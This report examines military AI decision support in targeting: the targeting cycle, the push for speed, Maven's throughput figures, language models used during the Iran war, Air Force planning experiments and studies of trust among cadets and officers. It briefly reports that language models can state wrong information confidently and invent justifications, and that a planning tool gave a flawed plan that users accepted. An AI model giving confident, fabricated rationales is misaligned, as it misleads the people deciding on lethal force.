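# Human judgement, decision speed and transparency in military AI decision support

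## What is military AI decision support, and what does the human decide?

A military AI decision support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to analyse data and offer assessments or recommendations, which a person may accept or reject. Armed forces use such software for supply, maintenance, wargaming and other tasks. Most of the debate about it concerns targeting, which means choosing what to act against and which weapon or less violent means to use.

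In targeting, a program may identify a vehicle in drone video, connect it with an intercepted radio call, put it on a ranked list and propose a way to hit it. An officer then decides whether to act on the proposal. The United States has deployed one such product, the Maven Smart System, across its military commands. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists Ukraine, Israel and China among the countries that have adopted or tried similar tools. Supporters hope these tools will make decisions faster and better informed and reduce civilian deaths, while critics fear that officers will end up approving conclusions that nobody present can check.

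### What AI added

Militaries had decision support long before they had machine learning. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the 1970s, when developers wrote intricate decision trees by hand. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a study by Arthur Holland Michel commissioned by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives an example of this older kind of tool, a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The same inputs always give the same answer, and a user could check it with pencil and paper. But somebody has to write every rule. A system with too many rules becomes impossible to maintain, and it can't help with cases its rules don't cover.

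With machine learning, developers supply examples instead of rules. They give the program thousands of pictures, some labelled "missile", and it builds a statistical model of the features that tend to go with that label. It then scores how closely a new picture matches. Such a model can handle more variety than anyone could write rules for, but Holland Michel notes that it may give different answers to the same or similar inputs, that the reason for an answer may be unclear, and that it can fail in ways testing did not reveal.

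Wood and colleagues describe image models that recognise tanks, aircraft or soldiers in live video, and other models that sort through telephone calls, radar returns and social media posts. Data fusion joins these streams into one picture of a place or a person, and ranking orders the results by supposed importance. Since about 2024 companies have also offered militaries large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) reports that one American start-up advertised a chatbot, supposedly trained on military doctrine and the law of armed conflict, to help choose a munition for a given target. A mistaken image label comes without reasons, but researchers at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warn that language models can state wrong information confidently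 and make up justifications for it.

*AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) divides the systems' output into descriptions, predictions and prescriptions. "Armoured vehicle at this grid reference" is a description, "probably an enemy tank, about to attack" is a prediction, and "strike it with artillery" is a prescription. One product may produce all three, and some products keep working after the decision. Once a human has approved a target, Maven can send the target data and the fire order to artillery units without anyone retyping them. Nadibaidze and her colleagues also object mildly to the word "support" because it assumes that the software helps, which is an empirical question.

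### Advice and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It need not contain AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish autonomous weapons from decision support systems by who makes the decision about a particular target. The user of an autonomous weapon decides in advance what type of target it may attack, in what area and for how many hours. The weapon's software then applies that decision to whatever its sensors detect. The user of a decision support system decides at the time whether to attack a particular target, such as a vehicle.

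A false identification by an autonomous weapon can lead directly to an attack, whereas one by a decision support system does harm only if someone believes it and acts on it. The safety of decision support therefore depends on whether users can challenge, correct or ignore its output. Decision support can also be used at almost any stage of planning, while autonomous weapons operate at the moment of attack.

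The American Patriot air defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Because the equipment is the same in both, Blanchard and Bruun conclude that whether a system counts as decision support can depend on how a force configures and commands it. Even when an officer has full authority to refuse, he or she may approve everything within seconds, and the system's mode will not show this. Nadibaidze and her colleagues point out that having a human "in the loop" does not guarantee any particular quality of human involvement.

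### One target, from sensor to damage report

Suppose an army suspects that a warehouse on the edge of a town holds rockets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the American doctrine on targeting, sets out a cycle of six phases, which may overlap or repeat.

The cycle starts before anyone looks at the warehouse, when the commander sets objectives, such as stopping rocket fire on a nearby city. The commander also issues guidance on priorities, how sure an identification must be and who may approve what. People do this work, and Blanchard and Bruun think AI support for it is still more aspiration than practice, although wargaming software may influence the objectives indirectly. Whoever later approves a target judges it against these objectives.

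Target development comes next, and it is the stage where software does the most. An image model marks trucks unloading long crates. A fusion program links the site to a telephone that has been in contact with a rocket unit, and a ranking program places the warehouse fourteenth on a list. An analyst then opens an electronic target folder, a set of linked pages holding the intelligence, planning and legal information. The analyst has to establish what the building is used for. If the risk of a mistake is high, or the building may also serve civilians, the commander can ask the intelligence agencies to vet it. Vetting is optional because checking every target would overwhelm the agencies, and the commander does not have to follow their answer.

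In the next step, validation, a board or similar body checks the warehouse against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders governing when the military may use force. Staff keep a separate no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals and religious sites. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe air planners passing round spreadsheets and slides whose versions drift apart, so that a site already moved to the no-strike list can still appear as a target in an old copy. A shared database would remove much of that risk, which is a good argument for the software. At this point the approver sees a folder entry with a picture, a stated function and a rank. The entry is unlikely to include the long stretches of video in which no truck came.

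NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* states explicitly that calling something a "target" does not settle any legal question, and that a legal assessment must still come before any attack.

In the third phase, specialists look for the building's weak points, match a weapon to them and estimate the effects, including the harm to people and property nearby. Computer models have long helped with these calculations, and AI might improve them by mapping the surrounding infrastructure. But Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that AI tools can reliably choose weapons and plan the attack, and would leave that work to experienced people. The advertised munitions chatbot was meant to do this work. At this point the approver sees a proposed weapon and a collateral damage estimate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff insist that no "mechanistic or numeric process" alone may settle whether to strike,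 and they refer the most sensitive cases to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

Next, the commander approves a prioritised list of targets and staff assign forces to them. Scheduling software suits this step because assigning aircraft to targets is similar to assigning delivery vans to addresses. The warehouse is now one of many targets on the list. An American air campaign routinely handles hundreds of targets in each planning cycle, and the approver may have little more than the summary, the map and the estimate to go on.

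During the fifth phase, the unit plans and flies the mission. Software can track the target and update its location, and the people in command can still call off the attack. If families have moved into the warehouse since the board met, the approver will learn of it only if a sensor or a person reports it. In combat assessment afterwards, software can compare images from before and after the attack and draft a report, and analysts judge whether the attack worked. They can tell from a collapsed roof that the bomb hit, but not whether there were rockets underneath. Their findings inform the next target list.

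All of this assumes that staff know about the target well in advance. When a launcher appears unexpectedly, they go through the same reasoning, usually within the current day, in what doctrine calls dynamic targeting. The Joint Chiefs ask for the same general standard of diligence but accept less detail.

### How advice shapes the choice

Commanders have always decided on material that others selected. Nadibaidze and her colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence staff perform 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. AI decision support changes who or what selects the material, and how many people have a chance to object before it reaches the commander.

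Holland Michel is concerned that a complex system can merge several steps, each of which used to involve a person, into a single output that the human at the end can only approve or refuse. The officer then has to decide whether to rely on the system, rather than judge separately whether the warehouse is a depot, whether the link to the rocket unit is sound and whether the damage estimate is believable. That decision gets harder with each step the software takes over.

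The order in which a system ranks sites also matters. A warehouse ranked fourteenth gets a careful look, but one ranked four-hundredth may get none, in which case nobody decides whether to strike it or watch it. Labels can also influence the decision. Wood and colleagues point to framing effects, the finding from psychology that people choose differently when the same facts are presented in different words. People are more likely to approve a strike on a "rocket depot, 85%" than on a "warehouse, use unconfirmed", though both labels might rest on the same pictures. The percentage can also mislead, since Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that image classifiers can report a wrong answer with high confidence. Somebody also chose the cut-off above which a site appears at all, perhaps an engineer, months earlier and far from the war. That choice was part of the targeting decision, even if no one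 thought of it that way at the time.

The approver still has to judge whether the evidence is good enough, whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive, and whether to wait. The ICRC holds that people must make the legal determinations, with software output as one source of information among others. "Meaningful human control" is the usual name for the requirement that the approver have the information, time and authority to decide whether to use force.

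### Trust, judgement and transparency

*Automation bias* means following a machine's advice more than its reliability warrants. A planner shows it when she accepts the label "rocket depot" although the folder contains a recent photograph of market stalls inside. A watch officer shows it when he overlooks a launcher in plain view because the software did not flag it. *Algorithm aversion* means rejecting a machine's advice when following it would be better. A commander shows it when he ignores the software's correct warning of an ambush because he once saw it mistake a tractor for a tank. *Calibrated trust* means relying on a system as much as its reliability in the current conditions warrants. An analyst with calibrated trust relies on an image model in the European winter conditions where its developers collected their pictures, but checks each detection when her unit moves to the desert.

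*Intuition* is fast judgement based on trained pattern recognition, and the person cannot fully state its steps. For example, a patrol leader might halt the column because the street feels wrong. *Practical judgement* is the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and act on it when rules do not settle the case. An officer uses it when sparing a lawful target because the village elders are about to change sides. Both can suffer under *time pressure*, which means having less time than a decision needs. Time pressure can come from an incoming missile or from a headquarters that sets a daily number of targets.

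*Opacity* is the condition in which a user, or anyone, cannot tell how a system got from its inputs to its output. For example, the list ranks the warehouse above a bridge, and neither the analyst nor the manufacturer can say why. People who call for "transparency" in response may want different things. An *explanation* reaches the user at the time of decision, such as a note beside the warehouse that its rank is based on truck movements and two telephone calls. *Traceability* means records that let others reconstruct the decision afterwards, so that an investigator can find which images, software version and officer put the warehouse on the list. *Public disclosure* is what a military tells legislatures, courts, allies and the public about its systems and their errors, such as in a yearly report to parliament on mistaken identifications. A force could keep perfect logs without the officer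 on duty knowing why the warehouse ranks fourteenth.

To check the warehouse, the officer must open the folder, look at the pictures and perhaps ask for another drone flight, all of which takes time. Holland Michel names faster decisions as a prominent reason for developing these systems, so each check gives up some of the speed they were meant to provide. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco add that leaders who see information move quickly may allot fewer people and hours to judgement, even though judgement has not sped up to match. The officer's own judgement is not open to inspection either. After twenty years of looking at such places, she may feel that this one is not a depot but be unable to say why. Her superior then has little time to find out whether the 85 per cent score or the officer's unease is right.

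## How much faster is targeting with AI, and what is the speed for?

Armed forces' reasons for wanting speed are older than the software, and some are much better than others.

### Why armed forces want to decide faster

John Boyd, an American fighter pilot turned military theorist, gave the argument its best-known form in briefings from the 1970s onwards. He described combat as a loop of four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. A pilot sees an enemy aircraft turn, works out what the turn means, chooses a response and moves the controls. By then the situation has changed, and the loop starts again. A pilot who completes the loop faster leaves the opponent responding to a situation that no longer exists. Boyd thought the same was true of armies, and officers now use "getting inside" the enemy's loop to mean acting before the other side has understood what is happening.

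Boyd gave most weight to the second step, orienting, which means using experience, training and earlier information to make sense of what one sees. If an army orients badly, acting faster only makes its mistakes happen sooner. Software clearly speeds up observing, because it scans images faster than people can, and acting, because it passes on approved fire orders automatically. It is much less clear whether it helps officers orient faster or lets them skip the step.

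Other reasons for speed are more practical. A mobile rocket launcher may fire and drive away within minutes, so a correct decision an hour later is useless. Analysts also have far more material than they can look at. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), which summarises an interview with the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, reports that more than 179 data feeds flow into the Maven Smart System. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) adds that seeing farther and hitting faster increase the amount of information a military has to process. Armed forces are therefore using AI partly to handle the information created by their earlier investments in speed.

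Competition with rivals is another reason for speed. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) note in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the United States, China and Russia are all experimenting with AI decision support in their command structures, which shortens the time between detecting something and firing at it. An officer who would rather take an hour may feel unable to if the enemy takes five minutes. The problem is that each side's gain in speed gives the other side a reason to become faster too.

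The Pentagon has accepted the case for faster decisions. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised a new era of American dominance through an "AI-first" strategy (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28. Military Times reported that within weeks Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg had made Maven a program of record, which gives it a settled place in the defence budget, and was pushing every service to adopt it by September. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, describes the aim as "making better decisions faster" (ExecutiveGov, *Cameron Stanley*). There is plenty of evidence that AI speeds up decisions, but less that it improves them.

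### Maven's figures and what they count

Maven began in 2017, when Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work set up a small team to bring machine learning into military operations and put a Marine colonel, Drew Cukor, in charge. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees revolted, and the data company Palantir became the main supplier. NATO acquired the system in March 2025. The Pentagon has allocated $2.3 billion to Maven for 2027, according to Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026).

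The 18th Airborne Corps, an American headquarters that deploys at short notice, did much to shape the present system. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the Corps developed it through a series of exercises named Scarlet Dragon. Software companies revised their tools in 90-day cycles, and soldiers tested them, first in simulations and eventually with live rounds fired at practice targets. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed, they told the developers directly.

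The most repeated claim about Maven's efficiency comes from this work. Probasco reports that, with roughly 20 people, the Corps matched the performance of the American cell of more than 2,000 staff that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These figures count staff, not targets processed, nominated for attack or struck. Probasco leaves out operational details because the system is in use, so the comparison does not include error rates. It also compares exercises with a real war. Kahn and colleagues cite Probasco for a hundredfold cut in targeting time, but the hundredfold difference is in the number of people.

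GZERO Media reports that, according to Manson, Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 a day afterwards. "Process" may mean only that the software put a label and a location on something and passed it along, and many such items would never reach a commander. The figure is therefore not evidence of 5,000 nominations a day, let alone 5,000 strikes.

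The figure from the war is for targets actually struck, with American forces hitting more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. Both Georgia Tech and Military Times take this number from the *Washington Post*. Military Times also reports that Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the same period. That is fewer than the number of targets hit, so a good part of the target list probably existed before the first day.

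The pace then dropped. O'Connor gives a total of 13,000 targets by the one-month mark, while The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, gives more than 13,000 in 38 days, which averages about 340 a day. If Maven really could process 5,000 candidates a day during the war, nearly fifteen for every target that American forces struck, then a shortage of candidates did not limit the campaign.

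None of these figures measures accuracy. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Military Times cites, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. The present system may well be more accurate, but a fivefold rise in volume is no evidence either way.

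### Which language models Maven uses now

Maven's language models sort and summarise what its image models and other tools find. During the opening of the Iran war, the main language model was Anthropic's Claude. Officials often used it to help compile one-page briefs for their superiors, according to a source quoted in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. The brief may be most of what the approver reads, so language models can directly affect his or her judgement.

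The day before the war began, Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using Anthropic's products. The company had insisted on contract terms that ruled out some uses of its software in mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

Accounts conflict on when the military stopped using Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said on September 10 that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But several people told the BBC in early October that the military had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. The Pentagon then said that it had stopped. On October 11, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that the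 department now used models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with downloadable ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and that the people building each application chose among them (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

Manson's figure of 5,000 therefore describes a system that included Claude. The newer models may be faster or slower, and may make different mistakes. Michael said that Maven's users liked recent versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok "way faster than both of them". Users can easily notice which models are popular and fast, but an analyst who had learned where Claude tended to go wrong would have to start again with its replacements, and would need a way to detect their mistakes.

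### The Air Force's planning experiments

A series of US Air Force experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) provides evidence on both speed and quality. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* describes the first round, held in Las Vegas in April 2025, in which companies and military programmers had two weeks to build prototype tools alongside serving personnel.

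The second round, in July and August, covered only the task of choosing the best available weapon for a target that someone had already identified. Six company teams and one military team watched crews do this without AI, built tools for them, and then compared the crews' performance with and without the tools. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the tools made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people working alone. They were about as accurate as the humans. One tool's recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time, and the Air Force believes a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 per cent.

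Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A person reading all of one tool's solutions in that hour would have about 0.6 seconds for each. In practice, a ranking program would have to discard nearly all of them before anyone looked, so the officer could easily see no more options than before.

In the third round, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel and tools from six companies wrote whole courses of action for the same problems, using the same briefing of about 20 pages. The problems included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled, drifting ship. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports that the humans took about 19 minutes and that the Air Force judged 48 per cent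 of their plans viable and tactically valid. It reports that the tools were up to 90 per cent faster, which would mean about two minutes, and that the best of them reached 97 per cent. The U.S. Air Force's *Human machine teaming in battle management* gives the machines' time as "tens of seconds".

This result counts against the assumption that faster plans must be worse, but it compares the best of six tools with typical human planners. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, pointed out that the organisers had deliberately taken people outside their normal training, put them under stress and given them one hour. Most knew air operations, and one junior participant had no experience with electronic warfare. The planners also had to work with unclassified stand-ins for the networks and data they normally use. People forgot or misremembered parts of the briefing, while the best software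 retained all of it. But the company behind the winning tool had first cleaned the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its program could use. In a war, a staff would have to repeat that work whenever the information changed.

Ohlund also said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action was only one of 13 steps in producing an executable plan. If the other 12 take as long as before, saving 17 minutes on this one may not matter much.

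An instant plan can slow a team down. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a July 2025 wargame at the US Army War College in which a team asked Donovan, a planning tool that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, for an early solution. The plan came almost at once and looked sound, but it ignored limits on resources. In Boyd's terms, the team had decided before it had oriented. It worked from the wrong picture of the problem for 30 minutes before noticing, and even then one player defended the plan with the words "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and GPT-4o is far behind current models.

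### Minutes per target

How much checking a headquarters can do at these volumes is a matter of simple arithmetic:

minutes per target = reviewers × hours × 60 ÷ targets

Suppose that ten reviewers are on duty at every moment of a 24-hour day. Together they have 14,400 minutes, or 14.4 minutes for each of 1,000 targets and 2.9 minutes for each of 5,000. The number of reviewers is an assumption chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, and does not describe any real headquarters. Doubling it would double the time per target, while requiring two people to review each target independently would halve that time.

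In 14 minutes a reviewer can open the target folder, compare pictures from different dates and telephone the analyst who wrote the entry, while just under three minutes is enough only to read the summary and look at one image. To keep the 14-minute review as the volume rose from 1,000 to 5,000, the headquarters would need 50 reviewers on duty at once, or about 150 people working eight-hour shifts. But a smaller staff is one of the main attractions of Maven. Probasco reports that Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to leave a target alone. If the 20-person cell had to make all of them, each person would have 1.2 minutes per decision.

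Sankar's figures are more extreme. Stan reports him saying that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. Assuming eight-hour working days, the planning time per strike has fallen from about four hours of one person's work to 14.4 seconds. Sankar sells the product, and the planning he described may not include every later check. Even so, a person can confirm in 14 seconds that a plan exists but can hardly read it. Whatever thought the 50 planners gave each target now has to come from the software or a later reviewer.

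The average can mislead because many targets are easy, such as a row of fighter jets on a military runway, and a sensible staff would spend less time on those. With ten reviewers and 5,000 targets, spending one minute on each of 4,500 easy cases would leave almost 20 minutes for each of the other 500. This only works if the staff can tell which 500 are difficult. If the software does the sorting, a target it misidentifies with high confidence would be classed as easy and reviewed for only one minute.

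Some review can take place before the day of the attack. Analysts may have studied a fixed site for years before a war. Such work goes out of date, though, so somebody has to check shortly before the strike whether anything has changed. Press reports blame outdated intelligence for the attack on a school in Minab on the first day of the Iran war. A high tempo cuts the time for this final check more than for earlier review. Manson describes a targeter clicking "accept" on one suggestion after another, and says that the military's ability to verify or cross-check is eroding.

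### Does the faster side win?

The Iran war has become the main test of the claim that speed brings victory, and so far it has given that claim little support. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI was helping American leaders make smarter decisions faster than the enemy could react. This is almost exactly Boyd's argument. By July, according to Axios sources cited by O'Connor, Cooper was telling Washington that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted". In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few tankers were using the Strait of Hormuz because of the danger.

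Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that "leaders have conflated speed/scale with military victory". He argues that commanders use the systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that the systems do not assess whether more strikes will achieve the country's aims. The number of targets struck is easy to count and rises every day, so it can be mistaken for progress. O'Connor notes that American officials had already remarked on running short of targets in Korea and Afghanistan, long before Maven. AI seems to have brought the United States to that point more quickly.

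Defenders of a fast tempo can point to military results. In The Washington Institute's analysis, Brennan cites Cooper's statement that American forces achieved their military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to project power beyond its borders. On this view, commanders should answer for military tasks and politicians for the purpose of the war, and an empty target list may mean that the forces completed their tasks. Speed also saved American lives. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, credits AI with cutting the time it takes to get threat intelligence into a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

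The point about cockpit warnings is convincing. A missile battery that switches on its radar is an immediate danger, so the crew has to react at once, and a false alarm usually causes no more than a detour. The claim about military objectives is weaker. Cooper was judging his own campaign, and Iran's continuing attacks fit poorly with the claim that it had lost much of its power to threaten the region. Turse (2026), in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives*, concluded in June that the president had achieved none of his stated goals. Striking 13,000 targets quickly was therefore not enough to achieve them, though this does not prove that a slower campaign would have gone better.

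The reply also confuses the speed of striking with the speed of deciding. Striking many places on one day can matter greatly, because surprise is lost after the first explosion and leaders and launchers scatter. But a country that chooses the date of its attack can decide slowly and still strike quickly. According to Sankar, 50 planners could prepare a day of 1,000 strikes in two weeks before they had AI, so for the opening day the software mainly saved labour and preparation time. Its speed matters more from the second day on, when a surviving launcher may come out of a tunnel and be gone in ten minutes. There is no such deadline for reviewing a building that has stood on the same site for ten years. If reviewers have only three minutes for it, that is because their own headquarters has decided how many targets they must review.

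## Do military personnel trust AI recommendations too much or too little?

A reviewer who has three minutes to assess a building cannot redo the analysis behind a recommendation, so she must decide how much to rely on the software. Experiments on soldiers and cadets have more often found reluctance to rely on AI than the over-reliance most critics expect. However, accounts from Gaza and the American military describe people approving one suggestion after another.

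An officer's approval rate alone does not show whether she trusts an AI system too much or too little. If 98 of its 100 suggestions are correct, she may be doing her job well by accepting nearly all of them. Researchers can detect automation bias only from how she handles the two wrong suggestions, and algorithm aversion only from how she handles the rest. In an experiment, they know which suggestions are wrong because they planted the errors themselves, but in a war often nobody knows.

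### Aircraft identification at West Point

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn of CSET began this line of research with civilians. In a 2022 study published in 2024, they asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with the help of advice. They expected people who knew almost nothing about AI to reject its advice, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and trust to level off among people who knew more. The results roughly followed this pattern. If the pattern is right, a short introductory course could make some officers more likely to trust AI too much. But the evidence about the most knowledgeable people is limited, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's questions about AI correctly.

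In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had to say whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practised five times without a time limit and learned at once whether they were right. They then did ten trials with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In the five easier trials, they could see enough to work out the answer.

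Each participant answered before seeing any advice. They then saw a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, with a note that the source had been extensively tested or was still being tested. They could keep their first answer or change it. The researchers randomized whether the advice was correct. In a control condition, participants received no advice and could not change their answers.

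The main results concern AI advice in the easier trials:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice, share of trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong advice, modelled share of trials with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to right advice, share of trials analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second and third rows describe the same behaviour with different denominators. Cadets switched to wrong advice 20 times, which is 3.9 per cent of 516 trials. But the advice was wrong in only about half of those trials, and 20 out of roughly 258 is 7.8 per cent. The modelled figure of 8.3 per cent is close to that and also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. The modelled figures are the relevant ones for judging how often a person will follow the AI when it is wrong, which is about one time in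 twelve for cadets and more than one in six for the public.

The figure for rejected advice is probably a poor measure of aversion to AI advice, because it probably includes cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to switch. Otherwise, 229 failures to switch in about 258 trials with correct advice would mean that cadets rejected correct advice almost nine times in ten, which is less likely. With five easier trials for each of 236 cadets, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 trials with AI advice in all. The 516 trials analysed must therefore include those in which the AI agreed with the cadet.

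If the cadets' first answers in the timed trials were 77 per cent accurate, as in practice, they would already have been right in about 199 of the 258 trials with correct advice. The advice could have helped them in the other 59, and they switched in 29 of those, or about half. When wrong advice contradicted a right answer, they would have switched only about one time in ten. These figures are illustrative, because the time limit probably lowered their accuracy, but they suggest that the cadets could tell good advice from bad fairly well. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

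Cadets also changed their answers more often when a note described the source as well tested (8.5 per cent of trials) than when it did not (4.6 per cent). Whether the source was an AI or a human made almost no difference. The researchers see this as a sign of calibrated trust. But the "well tested" source in the experiment was wrong as often as the other one, so the cadets were relying on a statement about reliability. That is sensible if the statement is true. In a headquarters, such a statement would come from the manufacturer or higher command.

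It is also uncertain whether West Point's teaching explains the difference. The cadets scored nearly twice as high as the public on knowledge of AI, and they were more doubtful that AI is more accurate than people. Yet in the statistical model, a person's background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. Members of the public were right in only 52 per cent of practice trials, close to chance, so they may have followed advice because they were guessing. The model adjusts for practice scores, so guessing is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but cadets differ from other students in many ways besides their courses on AI.

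The two surveys were also three years apart, and ChatGPT was released in between. The researchers reply that recognising a tail shape does not depend on knowing about technology. That is true, but willingness to take a machine's advice might depend on it. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. Horowitz himself told Defense One (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

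Two features of the design probably matter more for war. The software's failure to flag an aircraft could not cause anyone to miss it, so the experiment did not test this kind of automation bias error. The software's advice was also wrong half the time, which keeps people alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people make more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with erratic ones. Officers may therefore be most at risk from software they have come to trust because it is usually right.

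### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

A much larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026, *Journal of Conflict Resolution*), used participants closer to the actual work. The legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky, the security researcher Ryan Shandler and the political scientist Michael Gross built a replica of a decision support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The basic comparison was between intelligence from an AI system and intelligence from human analysts, as Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler (2025) set out in *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*.

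*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports no evidence of automation bias. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. This gap disappeared when participants were given more detailed information. The summaries of the study give the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is unclear how many decisions the preference would change.

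The Israeli participants became warier of the AI as the expected collateral damage rose, the reverse of what a common theory in military ethics predicts. According to this theory, called "moral buffering", people lean on a machine to spare themselves guilt if things go wrong, so officers should rely on it most when many civilians may die. The participants may have wanted a human colleague to share the responsibility, or they may have thought that a person would understand the situation better.

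It is harder to say whether they trusted the AI too little. Preferring a human source counts as algorithm aversion only if the software deserved at least as much trust. An officer who knows nothing about a system's error rate may have good reason to prefer an analyst whose work she knows.

The result for explanations has the same problem. According to the abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) reproduced in *AI for Military Support*, "explainable AI" features reduced aversion and promoted more thoughtful evaluation. One of his readers, summarising the article's figures, describes the added information as three points of source data for each strike. Showing officers the sources is an improvement because it gives them something to check. But if the main effect is that they approve more of the AI's recommendations, the explanations help only when those recommendations are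 right.

According to the same reader's summary, participants who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes, as did men and political conservatives. Participants with more technological literacy differed from others in how certain they felt about their decisions. None of these traits has much to do with the quality of a recommendation. Someone who wants revenge may approve a strike because the software offers a chance to take it, without having any opinion of the software.

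Shereshevsky asks readers to treat the findings with caution because they come from a single study. He mainly objects that legal scholars have repeated the claim about automation bias so often, with so little evidence, that it may become conventional wisdom. That objection seems fair, but a preference for human sources in one experiment does not rule out automation bias among people who use a system every day.

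### Officers' opinions and cadets' shots

Paul Lushenko, an American Army officer and political scientist, has studied what officers and cadets say they would trust. In a conjoint experiment on AI for strategic decisions, he asked senior American officers to judge a series of imaginary cases whose features varied at random, in order to measure how much each feature affected their judgement. Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, have also surveyed American cadets about future war. Kahn and colleagues summarise this work as showing that military respondents trust AI in theory but hold conservative views about its proper use and oversight.

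These surveys record opinions about hypothetical systems, and an officer who supports strict oversight in a questionnaire may still accept a suggestion when tired on duty. Still, the surveys are evidence against the idea that soldiers trust computers uncritically. Low trust can also do harm. The Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* gives the example of targeting approvals that take longer because service members do not trust the technology. Kahn and colleagues describe a deadly case from 1988, when the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. They say the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

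Australian researchers Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues studied behaviour rather than opinions in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*. They had 81 officer cadets control a simulated remote gun that protected a patrol. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached with an object such as a rifle or a camera. Some clips had labels like those of image recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The cadets were allowed to fire only if they had positively identified hostile intent.

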